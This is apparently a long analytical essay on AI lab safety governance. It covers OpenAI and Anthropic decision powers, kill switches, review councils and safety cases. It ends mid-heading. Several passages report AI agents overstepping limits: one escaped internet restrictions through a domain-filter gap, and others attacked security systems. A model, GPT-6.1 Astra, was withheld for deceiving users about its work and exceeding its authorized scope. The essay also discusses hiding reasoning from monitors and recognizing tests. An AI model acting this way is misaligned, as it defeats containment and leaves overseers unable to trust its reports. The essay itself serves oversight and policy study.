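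OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave the board committee's powers a firmer basis. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before letting the company go ahead. California's are in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware's in a statement of no objection. Four of them bear directly on safety decisions:

- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of shareholders.
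- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee may require the company to reduce a risk, and this includes halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may observe all meetings of the company's board.

Zico Kolter, the chair, told the Associated Press soon afterwards that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had (*Who is Zico Kolter?*, The Independent). The main change may therefore be who can object if OpenAI takes those powers away. A company can usually rewrite its own policy, but OpenAI now also has commitments to two state officials, who meet its leaders regularly and can hire experts at the foundation's expense.

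The foundation also controls who sits on the company's board, since it alone appoints the directors and it can remove them. This gives the committee some backing if management refuses to comply, though most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would be judging a dispute that involved it.

The public still cannot tell how far the committee's approval right extends. OpenAI has not published the contract that creates this right or the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, and it has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The agreements have the committee oversee safety practices in both development and deployment, but Not For Private Gain describes the committee's halting power as applying to releases. It is therefore unclear whether the committee can stop a training run over management's objection. Not For Private Gain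 has asked OpenAI to publish the terms and confirm that they would survive a stock market listing.

The requirement to consider only the mission is even harder to check. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with it, citing the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. A serious failure is a reason to ask what the directors considered, but it doesn't show that they put profit first. They may not have known about the problem, or may have weighed the right things and judged badly. Minutes or written reasons would help distinguish these cases.

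### Anthropic's decision path

Anthropic leaves ordinary decisions to its executives but reserves one kind of argument for the board. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, experts draft a Risk Report, other staff criticize it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards.

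This changes if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what other companies are doing. Suppose Anthropic's experts find a serious risk in a model, but rivals already offer models that are about as dangerous. Holding the model back might then reduce the total risk very little. Anthropic calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis". If it plays a major role in a decision to move forward, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

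The rule addresses a real risk, because every company in a race can point to its rivals, and executives who compete with those rivals every day are likely to find the argument persuasive. The trigger for the vote is weak, though, because the policy does not say who decides whether the argument has played a "major role". Executives who wanted to avoid a vote could base their case on the model's benefits instead. The board and the Trust might notice this when they read the report, but the model could already be in use by then. The rule also covers only the periodic Risk Reports, and the policy requires no similar vote for the separate analyses of models released between them.

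OpenAI's framework treats the same argument differently. The company may adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must then find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The framework does not require a board vote on the change. A new charter could combine OpenAI's tighter limits on what the company may do with Anthropic's conditions, which make it harder for executives to decide alone.

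Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until, as far as it can tell, it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction.

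Both promises depend on Anthropic's assessment of its competitors, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. Most cases will probably fall between the two, with some rivals close behind and some of them careless. Executives remain free to pause in those cases, and version 3.1 stated this more clearly, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). But because pausing is optional in those cases, a worried employee has no commitment to enforce.

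The officer's other powers include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, reviewing major contracts, and settling how to interpret the policy. An officer who can decide what a rule means could weaken it without changing its text, so the board needs to see those interpretations. Anthropic has some protection against misuse of the post. At least one executive who can receive reports of noncompliance does not answer to the officer, and there must also be a way for reports about the officer to reach a board member.

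The table compares who holds each power at the two companies. The entries for OpenAI combine version 2 of its framework with the 2025 agreements.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advise on the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Subject experts and internal reviewers |
| Approve going ahead | Chief executive or designee; the board committee also has a contractual approval right of unknown scope | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust too, if marginal risk plays a major role |
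| Halt a release from above | Board committee; the full board may reverse any decision | No separate halting power for the board or the Trust in the policy |
| Change the policy | Leadership, after the council's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust |

The last row matters because an OpenAI executive who dislikes a limit in the framework can approve a revision to it, though the board can reverse that decision. Anthropic's executives can only propose a change. But requiring a board vote does not guarantee that a limit will last, since version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework ended the company's old commitment to pause.

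### The evidence from past decisions

Formal powers may go unused, and management may get around them. In the interview that followed the restructuring, Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted or altered a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. In May 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, which had also caused delays, and that nobody had pushed back.

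This testimony is the best public evidence that OpenAI's committee affects what the company does. It also suggests that a question can have the same effect as an order, at least if the company will not release a model until it has answered. Not For Private Gain, which is otherwise critical of OpenAI, cites the testimony in rating the company "compliant" on the halting power.

Kolter did not identify the models in his testimony or explain what worried the committee. Outsiders don't know how long the delays lasted or how many releases the committee reviewed, so they can't tell how often its reviews lead to delays. The company accepted the requests he described, so there has been no public test of whether the committee can prevail over a chief executive who refuses.

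There is also no public account of what the committee knew before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain wants the company to disclose whether the committee's members had heard about the earlier failures to contain its models, and when and why they have used their powers.

The Deployment Safety Board, an older joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, was supposed to examine new models before release, but it had trouble at an earlier step, when people decided whether a launch needed its review. In 2024 Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 using an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged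 that some of them had used an early version and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

In 2025, Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* reported two further incidents. By her account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told its directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the records and found approval for only one. In 2023, Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary. The company's top lawyer told her he had not said the review was unnecessary.

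Microsoft's admission makes the India case the best established of the three. The claims about Altman rest largely on the accounts of people who were in conflict with him, and a misunderstanding could explain them just as well as an intention to mislead. OpenAI's main reply concerns his brief removal in November 2023. A law firm's review found that the directors removed him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety. That finding does not establish whether each release had been approved.

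On any reading, the joint board could not rely on others to tell it that a review was due. OpenAI's current framework improves on this by letting the Safety Advisory Group settle doubtful cases, but someone still has to tell the group about them. A charter can go further by requiring the release system to reject any launch without a valid approval number from the council's secretary. Product staff could not then skip the review by mistake, and a director could check a claimed approval in minutes.

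### Stopping work that is already running

A release can usually wait until the council meets, but a model that has escaped its test environment may do harm within minutes. People on duty must therefore be able to stop work that is already running, and often software must be able to stop it too.

OpenAI learned on 20 September 2026 that an agent in training had bypassed its internet restrictions. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* says the agent had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, and was supposed to search only a stored copy of web pages. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried and failed to query other search engines directly. It then found a gap in the filtering of domain names, the addresses that computers look up to reach a website, and used it to contact a public chatbot.

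The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported. The run then failed to stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

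More than two hours passed after a person started looking at the problem. Faster detection would have saved about 15 minutes at most. The responders needed a rule requiring them to stop the run first and discuss it afterwards, and a reliable way to stop it. Their hesitation probably did less damage than it might have, because the agent was looking for an answer to a search question. If a model were attacking another company's systems, a two-hour delay could matter a great deal.

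OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running a model to produce output) for its most capable models. Before restarting, it required confirmation that it had closed the gap and further attempts by its own testers to break the system. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalized the behavior. The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, apparently counted from the day of the incident.

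This costly decision shows that OpenAI can stop its most important work at short notice. OpenAI said that "we" decided, which could mean the chief executive, the research leadership or the safety staff. A council should record who ordered a halt as carefully as it records who approved a launch. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the formal process worked or a few worried managers acted outside it.

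OpenAI had paused earlier, in August, in a more orderly way. It stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run while it studied smaller ones. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said staff would not be able to continue their workloads until the new requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This kind of halt ends when the work meets a standard, which is safer than ending it on a preset date.

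The August pause was narrower than the framework's rule, which requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, before it had published any specification of those safeguards, though it may have written one internally. The framework does not assign anyone to order the halt or certify that the conditions for ending it have been met. It should give these responsibilities to someone other than the person whose project has to stop.

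In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a technical response to the September failure. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the inference engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a monitor or a researcher has ordered the job to stop, the engine rejects the request. It also rejects every request when Control Room is unavailable, so a breakdown stops work rather than letting it continue unsupervised.

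The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the engines temporarily store recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. The rest of the job can keep running afterward, but it gets no more output from the model. Stopping the model's output at the engines is better than relying on each research program to shut itself down, because researchers constantly write and change those programs. This method works only for jobs that go through the controlled engines. OpenAI relies on separate systems to take down models it has released to customers.

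CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order. In September the system would have saved little time if the responders had still been unsure whether to give the order. CIOL adds that OpenAI has released no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

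Control Room also connects the stop to an earlier approval. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false, though the second held. A charter can provide that permission ends and the job stops as soon as any such assumption proves false. In a case like September's, the responder would then only have to establish whether the model had reached the internet.

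Before an emergency, the council should agree on which events require a stop. Afterward, it should protect staff who stopped a job in good faith and reserve the restart for itself or a senior officer who has seen the evidence. False alarms will waste some computing time, but a lab can measure the loss and improve its monitors, whereas a responder who fears blame for an unnecessary stop may repeatedly wait too long.

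### A veto or advice with a named decision-maker

For a planned release, the hardest choice is whether the council should be able to block the chief executive. One argument for a binding veto is that the executive answers for revenue, competition and the next round of funding, and may discount a warning about an unlikely disaster to keep a launch date. A council with a veto could stop the release without persuading the executive. Staff may also bring the council bad news more readily if they know it can act.

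But council members may hesitate to use a veto if their terms depend on the executive, as at OpenAI. An executive could also weaken the veto by appointing agreeable people or defining fewer projects as needing review. Members might soften their findings, since stating their doubts frankly would amount to blocking the product. And if a model that the council approved later caused harm, the executive could blame the council.

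Having the council advise a named executive, who then decides, avoids some of these problems. Members can write that the evidence is poor without having to decide the company's future, and everyone knows who accepted the risk. But the executive may find it too easy to note the council's concerns and proceed anyway, particularly if nobody outside the meeting sees the advice.

Clinical trials have long used advisory committees. A data monitoring committee, a group of experts independent of the sponsor, examines interim results and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor, usually a drug company or research institute, normally makes the final decision. The committee still has great influence because of its independence, and because its members can often see comparisons between treatments that the sponsor cannot and usually have stopping guidelines from before the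 trial began. A sponsor that ignored a warning about patient safety would also expect hard questions from regulators and ethics committees.

A lab's council has few of these advantages. Its members are mostly employees, the executive can see the same evidence, and no accepted statistical rule shows when a model has become too dangerous. The comparison therefore supports advisory power only where someone independent will learn in time to act that the executive has rejected the advice.

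The best arrangement for most large labs is probably to hold any release the council advises against unless a named executive overrules the council. To do so, the executive must sign a statement of reasons and send it, with the council's finding and any dissent, to the board safety committee. The committee then has a fixed period, perhaps five working days, to stop the release or demand further safeguards, and the release cannot go ahead before the period ends. OpenAI already has most of this arrangement, but it would need to add the waiting period and the duty to notify the committee.

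Such a rule would rarely slow a company down, because it would apply only when the council and the executive disagree. It would not apply to steps that reduce a risk, so an executive could still withdraw a model at once. Disagreements would also leave a written record, which is missing from the public account of OpenAI's two delays.

A lab without independent directors cannot use this arrangement because nobody above the executive could settle the dispute, so the case for a binding veto is stronger there. The founders would have to give up the power to remove council members while a decision is pending, because otherwise they could overturn any veto by changing the membership.

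## Taking a model through a review

A council can act only on cases that reach it, and the people closest to a launch have the least reason to refer them, so reviews should start automatically. The usual trigger is a planned move to a new stage, such as a large training run, first use by staff or a public release. A review should also follow a serious incident, a test score above a preset level, or a change such as new tools or a wider group of users. METR found that early company policies typically called for tests during training, before deployment and after it, so a council should expect to review the same model more than once.

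### From the trigger to the decision

The council's secretary opens a numbered case and writes down exactly what the company wants to do, such as "use by 200 engineers for 60 days", because the council can't assess a request as vague as "approval of the model". A case lead from outside the product team then assembles the evidence file. Testers write the Capabilities Report, and the staff who run the safeguards write the Safeguards Report. The head of each team signs a statement that the file omits nothing unfavorable, so the council knows whom to question if something was left out.

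The file must identify the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one point in training. Further training can change a model's behavior, so tests of an earlier checkpoint may not describe the version the company releases.

Five working days is a reasonable reading period for a major release. Members send written questions by the third day, and the case lead answers them before the meeting. If evidence arrives that could change the finding, the period starts again. In an urgent case the council could shorten the reading period to one day, but its approval should then expire after two weeks.

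Labs often want faster reviews. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who then led preparedness work there, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation speeds up testing, but council members still need time to think about a surprising result. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in an October 2026 essay that rushing from launch to launch leaves it too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

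At the start of the meeting, each member should write down a provisional finding, so that the first senior person to speak doesn't settle the matter. The testers then present their results, beginning with those they trust least. After questions, the voting members make three separate judgments: whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, whether the safeguards are sufficient for the proposed use, and what conditions to attach. Separating these judgments makes it harder to call a model weak because its safeguards are strong. The finding then goes to the executive who makes the decision.

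Each condition needs an owner, a deadline, a way to tell whether the owner has met it, and a consequence for failure. A monitoring rule OpenAI described in August 2026 has several of these features. If monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The slow shutdown on 20 September showed that a written rule was not enough to ensure a prompt stop.

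Approval should also end when the facts behind it change. Further training, new tools, a failed safeguard, a newly discovered attack method or a condition of approval not met on time should reopen the review. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has some triggers of this kind. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise a model report if later training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. For its most capable models, it also considers at least every six months whether the reports need updating.

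OpenAI reopened a deployment decision in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, then paused access after they saw failures that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Because the initial deployment was small, the mistake in the first review was probably much easier to correct.

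### What the evidence file contains

The table lists the parts of a usable file, with a question for each. Any member may ask any of the questions, but members from the named function know enough to recognize a poor answer.

| Part of the file | What it must contain | Who should question it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Checkpoint, intended users, tools and access; version of the safety framework in force | Legal: "What have we promised about this use, and to whom?" |
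| Capabilities Report | Every relevant test, with the number of attempts, the tools used, any discarded runs and the scores that would have caused concern | Research and evaluation: "What could the model do that these tests would have missed?" |
| Safeguards Report | Each route to harm, the safeguards against it, their measured performance and known ways around them | Engineering: "Is this safeguard running on the system people will actually use?" |
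| Security report | Who can reach the model's weights, recent access audits, results of attempts to break the controls | Security: "How would we learn of a theft or an escape, and how quickly?" |
| Operating plan | Expected use, alert volumes, staffing and response times | Operations and product: "Who answers the alerts on a Sunday night?" |
| Residual risk | What could still go wrong, how badly, and which assumptions the estimate depends on | Chair: "What would make us reverse this decision?" |
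| Objections and history | Staff warnings, outside findings, past incidents and unmet conditions from earlier decisions | Every member: "Who disagrees with this file, and have we heard from them?" |

The operating plan is easy to neglect because it looks like administration. Suppose customers run two million sessions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, giving staff 2,000 false alarms daily. If one reviewer can clear 50 a day, the company needs 40 reviewers for the false alarms alone, and more to examine real attacks. With a team of five, a monitor that performed well in testing could be nearly useless.

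### Safety cases

Council members have to work out how the evidence in the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report supports the decision, and a safety case sets out that reasoning. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and they tie the argument to a given context. A case for letting 200 engineers use a model therefore cannot justify releasing it to the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies safety cases to development, including training and fine-tuning.

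A safety case for a training run might start with the claim that the run poses no unacceptable risk to anyone outside the lab. Three other claims could support this one: the model cannot reach the internet, monitors will detect it if it does, and staff can stop it before it causes serious harm. Each claim needs a list of facts that would disprove it, as well as supporting evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out of the test environment.

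Members should check how the claims about containment and monitoring combine. If containment fails in one run in 100 and the monitors miss one escape in ten, the chance of an undetected escape is one in 1,000, provided the two failures are independent. But a model skilled enough to break out may also be able to hide from the monitors. If the monitors missed every escape of that kind, the chance could be as high as one in 100. Testing each layer separately would produce the same rates in both cases, so testers have to try to defeat both layers together.

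On 29 September 2026, nine days after the agent in training reached the internet, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes their three parts as alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers should clean the training data and avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks. They should also track whether the model recognizes tests, and set levels of test recognition that would block further progress. The automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions from the monitors. For containment, OpenAI recommends using models from the training run to attack the test environment and every service they could reach.

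IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a review in which several senior managers should examine each case and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The reviewers include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Leaders of the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The company should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade other models. This matters when a case reopens, because withdrawing the model would not undo its effect on later models.

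OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult. The September guidelines also excluded internal and external deployment. Within two months, OpenAI made part of the aspiration a requirement in its November rule for agent research.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that completing it would make a sufficient case for much more advanced systems. He also wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes. His most useful proposal is to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. If a lab counts only successful escapes, better containment could lower its incident rate even as its models become more inclined to escape.

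The guidelines also include dissents written as "pre-mortems", in which reviewers assume the run has gone badly wrong and explain how it happened. People who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so somebody else should write the pre-mortem.

### A worked example: twenty failed attempts

Suppose testers give a hypothetical model, Model K, the dangerous task of breaking into a protected test network, and it fails all 20 attempts. The draft file claims that its success rate is "below 10%". Twenty attempts are too few to support that claim, even though all of them failed.

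Let p be the model's true chance of success on each attempt. It fails any one attempt with probability 1 − p, and all 20 attempts, if they are independent, with probability (1 − p)^20. If p were 10%, the model would still fail all 20 attempts about 12% of the time (0.9^20), or in about one test series out of eight.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this result would have only a 5% chance:

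(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If all 20 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 14%, so the testers cannot write "below 10%" in the file. They would need 29 failures without a success to bring the bound just under 10%. With 60 failures and no successes, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates the bound, giving 15% for 20 attempts and 5% for 60. A single success in 60 attempts would raise the bound to almost 8%.

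The calculation depends on several assumptions that the council has to check:

- **Independent runs.** Sixty attempts that all used the same broken tool tell the council little more than one attempt. If the testers ran 20 versions of the task three times each, and the three results always agreed, they effectively have 20 results and a bound of 14%.
- **Full effort.** The bound describes how often the model succeeded under test. If it recognized the test and held back, its real ability could be far higher, and more runs of the same kind would not reveal this.
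- **Realistic conditions.** The task, tools and time limit must resemble those an attacker would have. A better search tool or a longer time limit could change the success rate.
- **A complete count.** Testers must report every attempt. If they dismiss one success as an invalid run, the bound is wrong.

Even a sound bound of 5% may not be very reassuring, because it applies to one attempt. At a success rate of 5%, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The council therefore has to ask how many attempts the company's access limits would allow. The "95%" describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that Model K is safe.

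### The resulting decision record

The council in this example returns the first file and asks for 40 more attempts. Model K fails those too. The council then writes this record:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Case | No. 31. Council met 12 May; accountable officer decided 13 May |
| Request | Internal use of Model K, checkpoint 7, by 200 engineers for 60 days |
| Rules and evidence | Safety framework, version 4.2; evidence file 31-C, closed 4 May |
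| Finding | Model K failed the network task in all 60 attempts. The 95% upper bound is 4.9% per attempt under the test conditions. The council accepts "below 10%" and rejects the draft's statement that the model "cannot perform the task". |
| Residual risk | Repeated attempts could succeed. Engineers could give the model tools that the testers did not use. |
| Condition | Model K gets no outside network access until the evaluation team runs 60 attempts with a version trained to do the task. Owner: head of evaluation. Due: 2 June. If the work is late or any attempt succeeds, all internal use stops and the case reopens. |
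| Dissent | Security member: "In 11 runs the model gave up early without an error. We can't tell inability from lack of effort. I would allow no internal use before the second tests." |
| Answer to the dissent | The majority agrees that effort is uncertain, but considers the network block sufficient for three weeks. |
| Vote and decision | Four to one in favor, with the product member not voting. The accountable officer accepts the advice and the residual risk. |
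| Also reopens if | Engineers add a new tool, a monitor detects an attempt to get around the network block, or the company retrains the model. |

The condition addresses the dissent, because training a version of the model to do the task gives testers a better chance of revealing any hidden ability. If that version fails another 60 attempts, the staff shouldn't combine the two sets to claim a bound of 2.5%, because each set tested a different model.

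Companies usually publish much less than this. For o3 and o4-mini, the first models released under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI published test results and said its Safety Advisory Group had determined that neither model reached the High threshold. That statement includes no record of a vote, dissent or conditions, so readers can't tell whether the group found the decision easy.

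### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

Astra took 25 days to go from a suspected Critical model to one that OpenAI was prepared to release. By 7 August 2026, before the final assessment, OpenAI was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and had extended monitoring to all use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model.

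Some Astra training had already stopped during the two-week pause that followed the Hugging Face breach. On 18 August, engineers still had to move a significant number of research workloads into more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because testers need to be able to run a model to gather evidence about it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the Astra model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

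Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

The first condition of the Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described Astra in similar terms, though the expert tests it published involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had unpublished evidence, or may have reasoned that a model able to defeat these two could defeat many others. Either way, it had to judge how far the results extended, and it chose the more cautious answer.

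The safeguard evidence is harder to assess. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the estimate shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. The company also uses classifiers, account monitoring and tighter limits for users it considers risky.

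OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding security systems when it faced very hard tasks, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident had done. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The text of the announcement does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on how often Astra would try. The improvement over Sol may be large, but Astra's true rate could be anywhere from negligible to several percent.

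OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm and released the model later in September. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. If a monitor flags an action, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review it, while a task running through the API stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). These limits applied to a more capable model than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the Hugging Face breach (Fortune, 2026).

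The board committee's part in the decision remains unconfirmed. OpenAI's three posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September mention neither the Safety and Security Committee nor the Safety Advisory Group, although the framework gives both a part in such decisions. Zico Kolter's testimony about two requested delays dates from May, so it can't refer to this decision. OpenAI may have followed every step, but outsiders can't check this from its account. The September post reports external attempts to defeat the safeguards but gives no results from the promised government tests, and it leaves further detail to a later document.

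### Writing the standard after the result

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards "at the moment of need", because the company had not yet published the promised Critical standard when it designated the model. OpenAI also commits in its Preparedness Framework to reviewing the framework at least once a year, and the latest version was by then 17 months old.

This order of events weakens the assurance that the safeguards were sufficient. Even honest people who write a standard after building the safeguards can set it at the level they have already reached. OpenAI had not published a required refusal rate, so nobody outside the company could compare the 91.5% rate with one.

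OpenAI could have drafted provisional requirements in 2025, such as a minimum refusal rate or a maximum time to stop an unauthorized action, and revised them openly as it learned more. In its defense, it could not have known then exactly how a Critical model would behave, and it learned things from the Hugging Face breach that an earlier standard would probably have missed. It also accepted real delays while it built the new controls. A council should ask for provisional requirements as soon as a model reaches the threshold below Critical.

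### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back for its behavior

On 28 September, less than a month after Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Associated Press (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

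Jain told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an interview thezvi quotes, that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It was also worse at staying within its authorized scope. It would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

The reported reasons were GPT-6.1 Astra's shortfalls on tests of how it behaved, with no mention of a capability threshold. Astra had crossed OpenAI's highest cyber threshold and still reached customers, because the company judged the safeguards adequate. A council that reviewed only dangerous capabilities could have missed the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra.

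Comparing a model with its predecessor gives reviewers a clear baseline, and a regression is hard to explain away. But each model in a series could improve slightly on the last and still be unsafe, so the council also needs a fixed minimum. OpenAI gave no figures for either regression in these accounts, so outsiders cannot judge how far below the bar the model fell.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the outcome, but the Associated Press attributes the decision only to OpenAI. Sam Altman described it on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. These accounts don't show whether Altman made the decision himself, accepted a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, or acted after the board committee objected. The decision may have been easier than Astra's, since OpenAI already had a new flagship model on sale.

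Reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed or scrapped the release. The company hoped to train future models from the same base model, and in November it described GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of "holding back" a model when it needs more time. Any later version would need a new evidence file. Its reviewers should also see the old one, to check whether the new training removed the deception or only made it harder to detect.

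### How reviews fail

Evidence can arrive too late or never reach the council. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees emailed top executives months before the models escaped, warning that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to meet release dates, and the employees said no further security measures followed. The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages. It isn't known whether the Safety Advisory Group saw them. A council should have its own address for warnings, and the secretary should add each warning to the relevant file with the response it received. If late evidence restarts the reading period, the release date has to move back too.

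Reviewers may also reinterpret a threshold once they know the result. Suppose Model K had succeeded three times, and someone then argued that the test network was too easy to count. The argument might be right, but nobody would have made it after 60 failures. Testers should write down the passing score and the grounds for excluding a run before they start. If the council later finds that the test was flawed, it can order a better one and keep the original result in the file. It can tighten a threshold at any time but should loosen one only for future models.

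After a release, the people who negotiated its conditions may have moved on to the next model. Safeguards that interrupt legitimate work will also annoy customers. OpenAI announced with Astra that it would keep adjusting its safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. That is reasonable, particularly when the people interrupted are defending their own systems, but a series of small adjustments could make a safeguard much weaker than the one the council approved. The company should retest the safeguard after each significant change and return to the council if it performs below the approved level.

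The secretary can keep a register of open conditions and read out the overdue ones at the start of every meeting. A team with an overdue condition should not get another approval until it has met that condition. For serious risks, the access system should withdraw permission automatically when a deadline is missed, as in Model K's record, so that nobody has to remember to do it.

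## What the law requires labs to record and keep

Model K's decision record contains more than any of the three American state laws on frontier AI would require a company to keep. Those laws mostly require a company to write down its safety process, publish an outline of its findings and report certain incidents. Raw test evidence includes evaluation transcripts, which record every prompt, output, tool call and result in a test run. A regulator could learn from a summary that Model K failed 60 times, but would need the transcripts to find the 11 runs in which it gave up early. Of the rules that apply to labs before any lawsuit or investigation begins, only the European ones cover some of this evidence.

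### The EU AI Act

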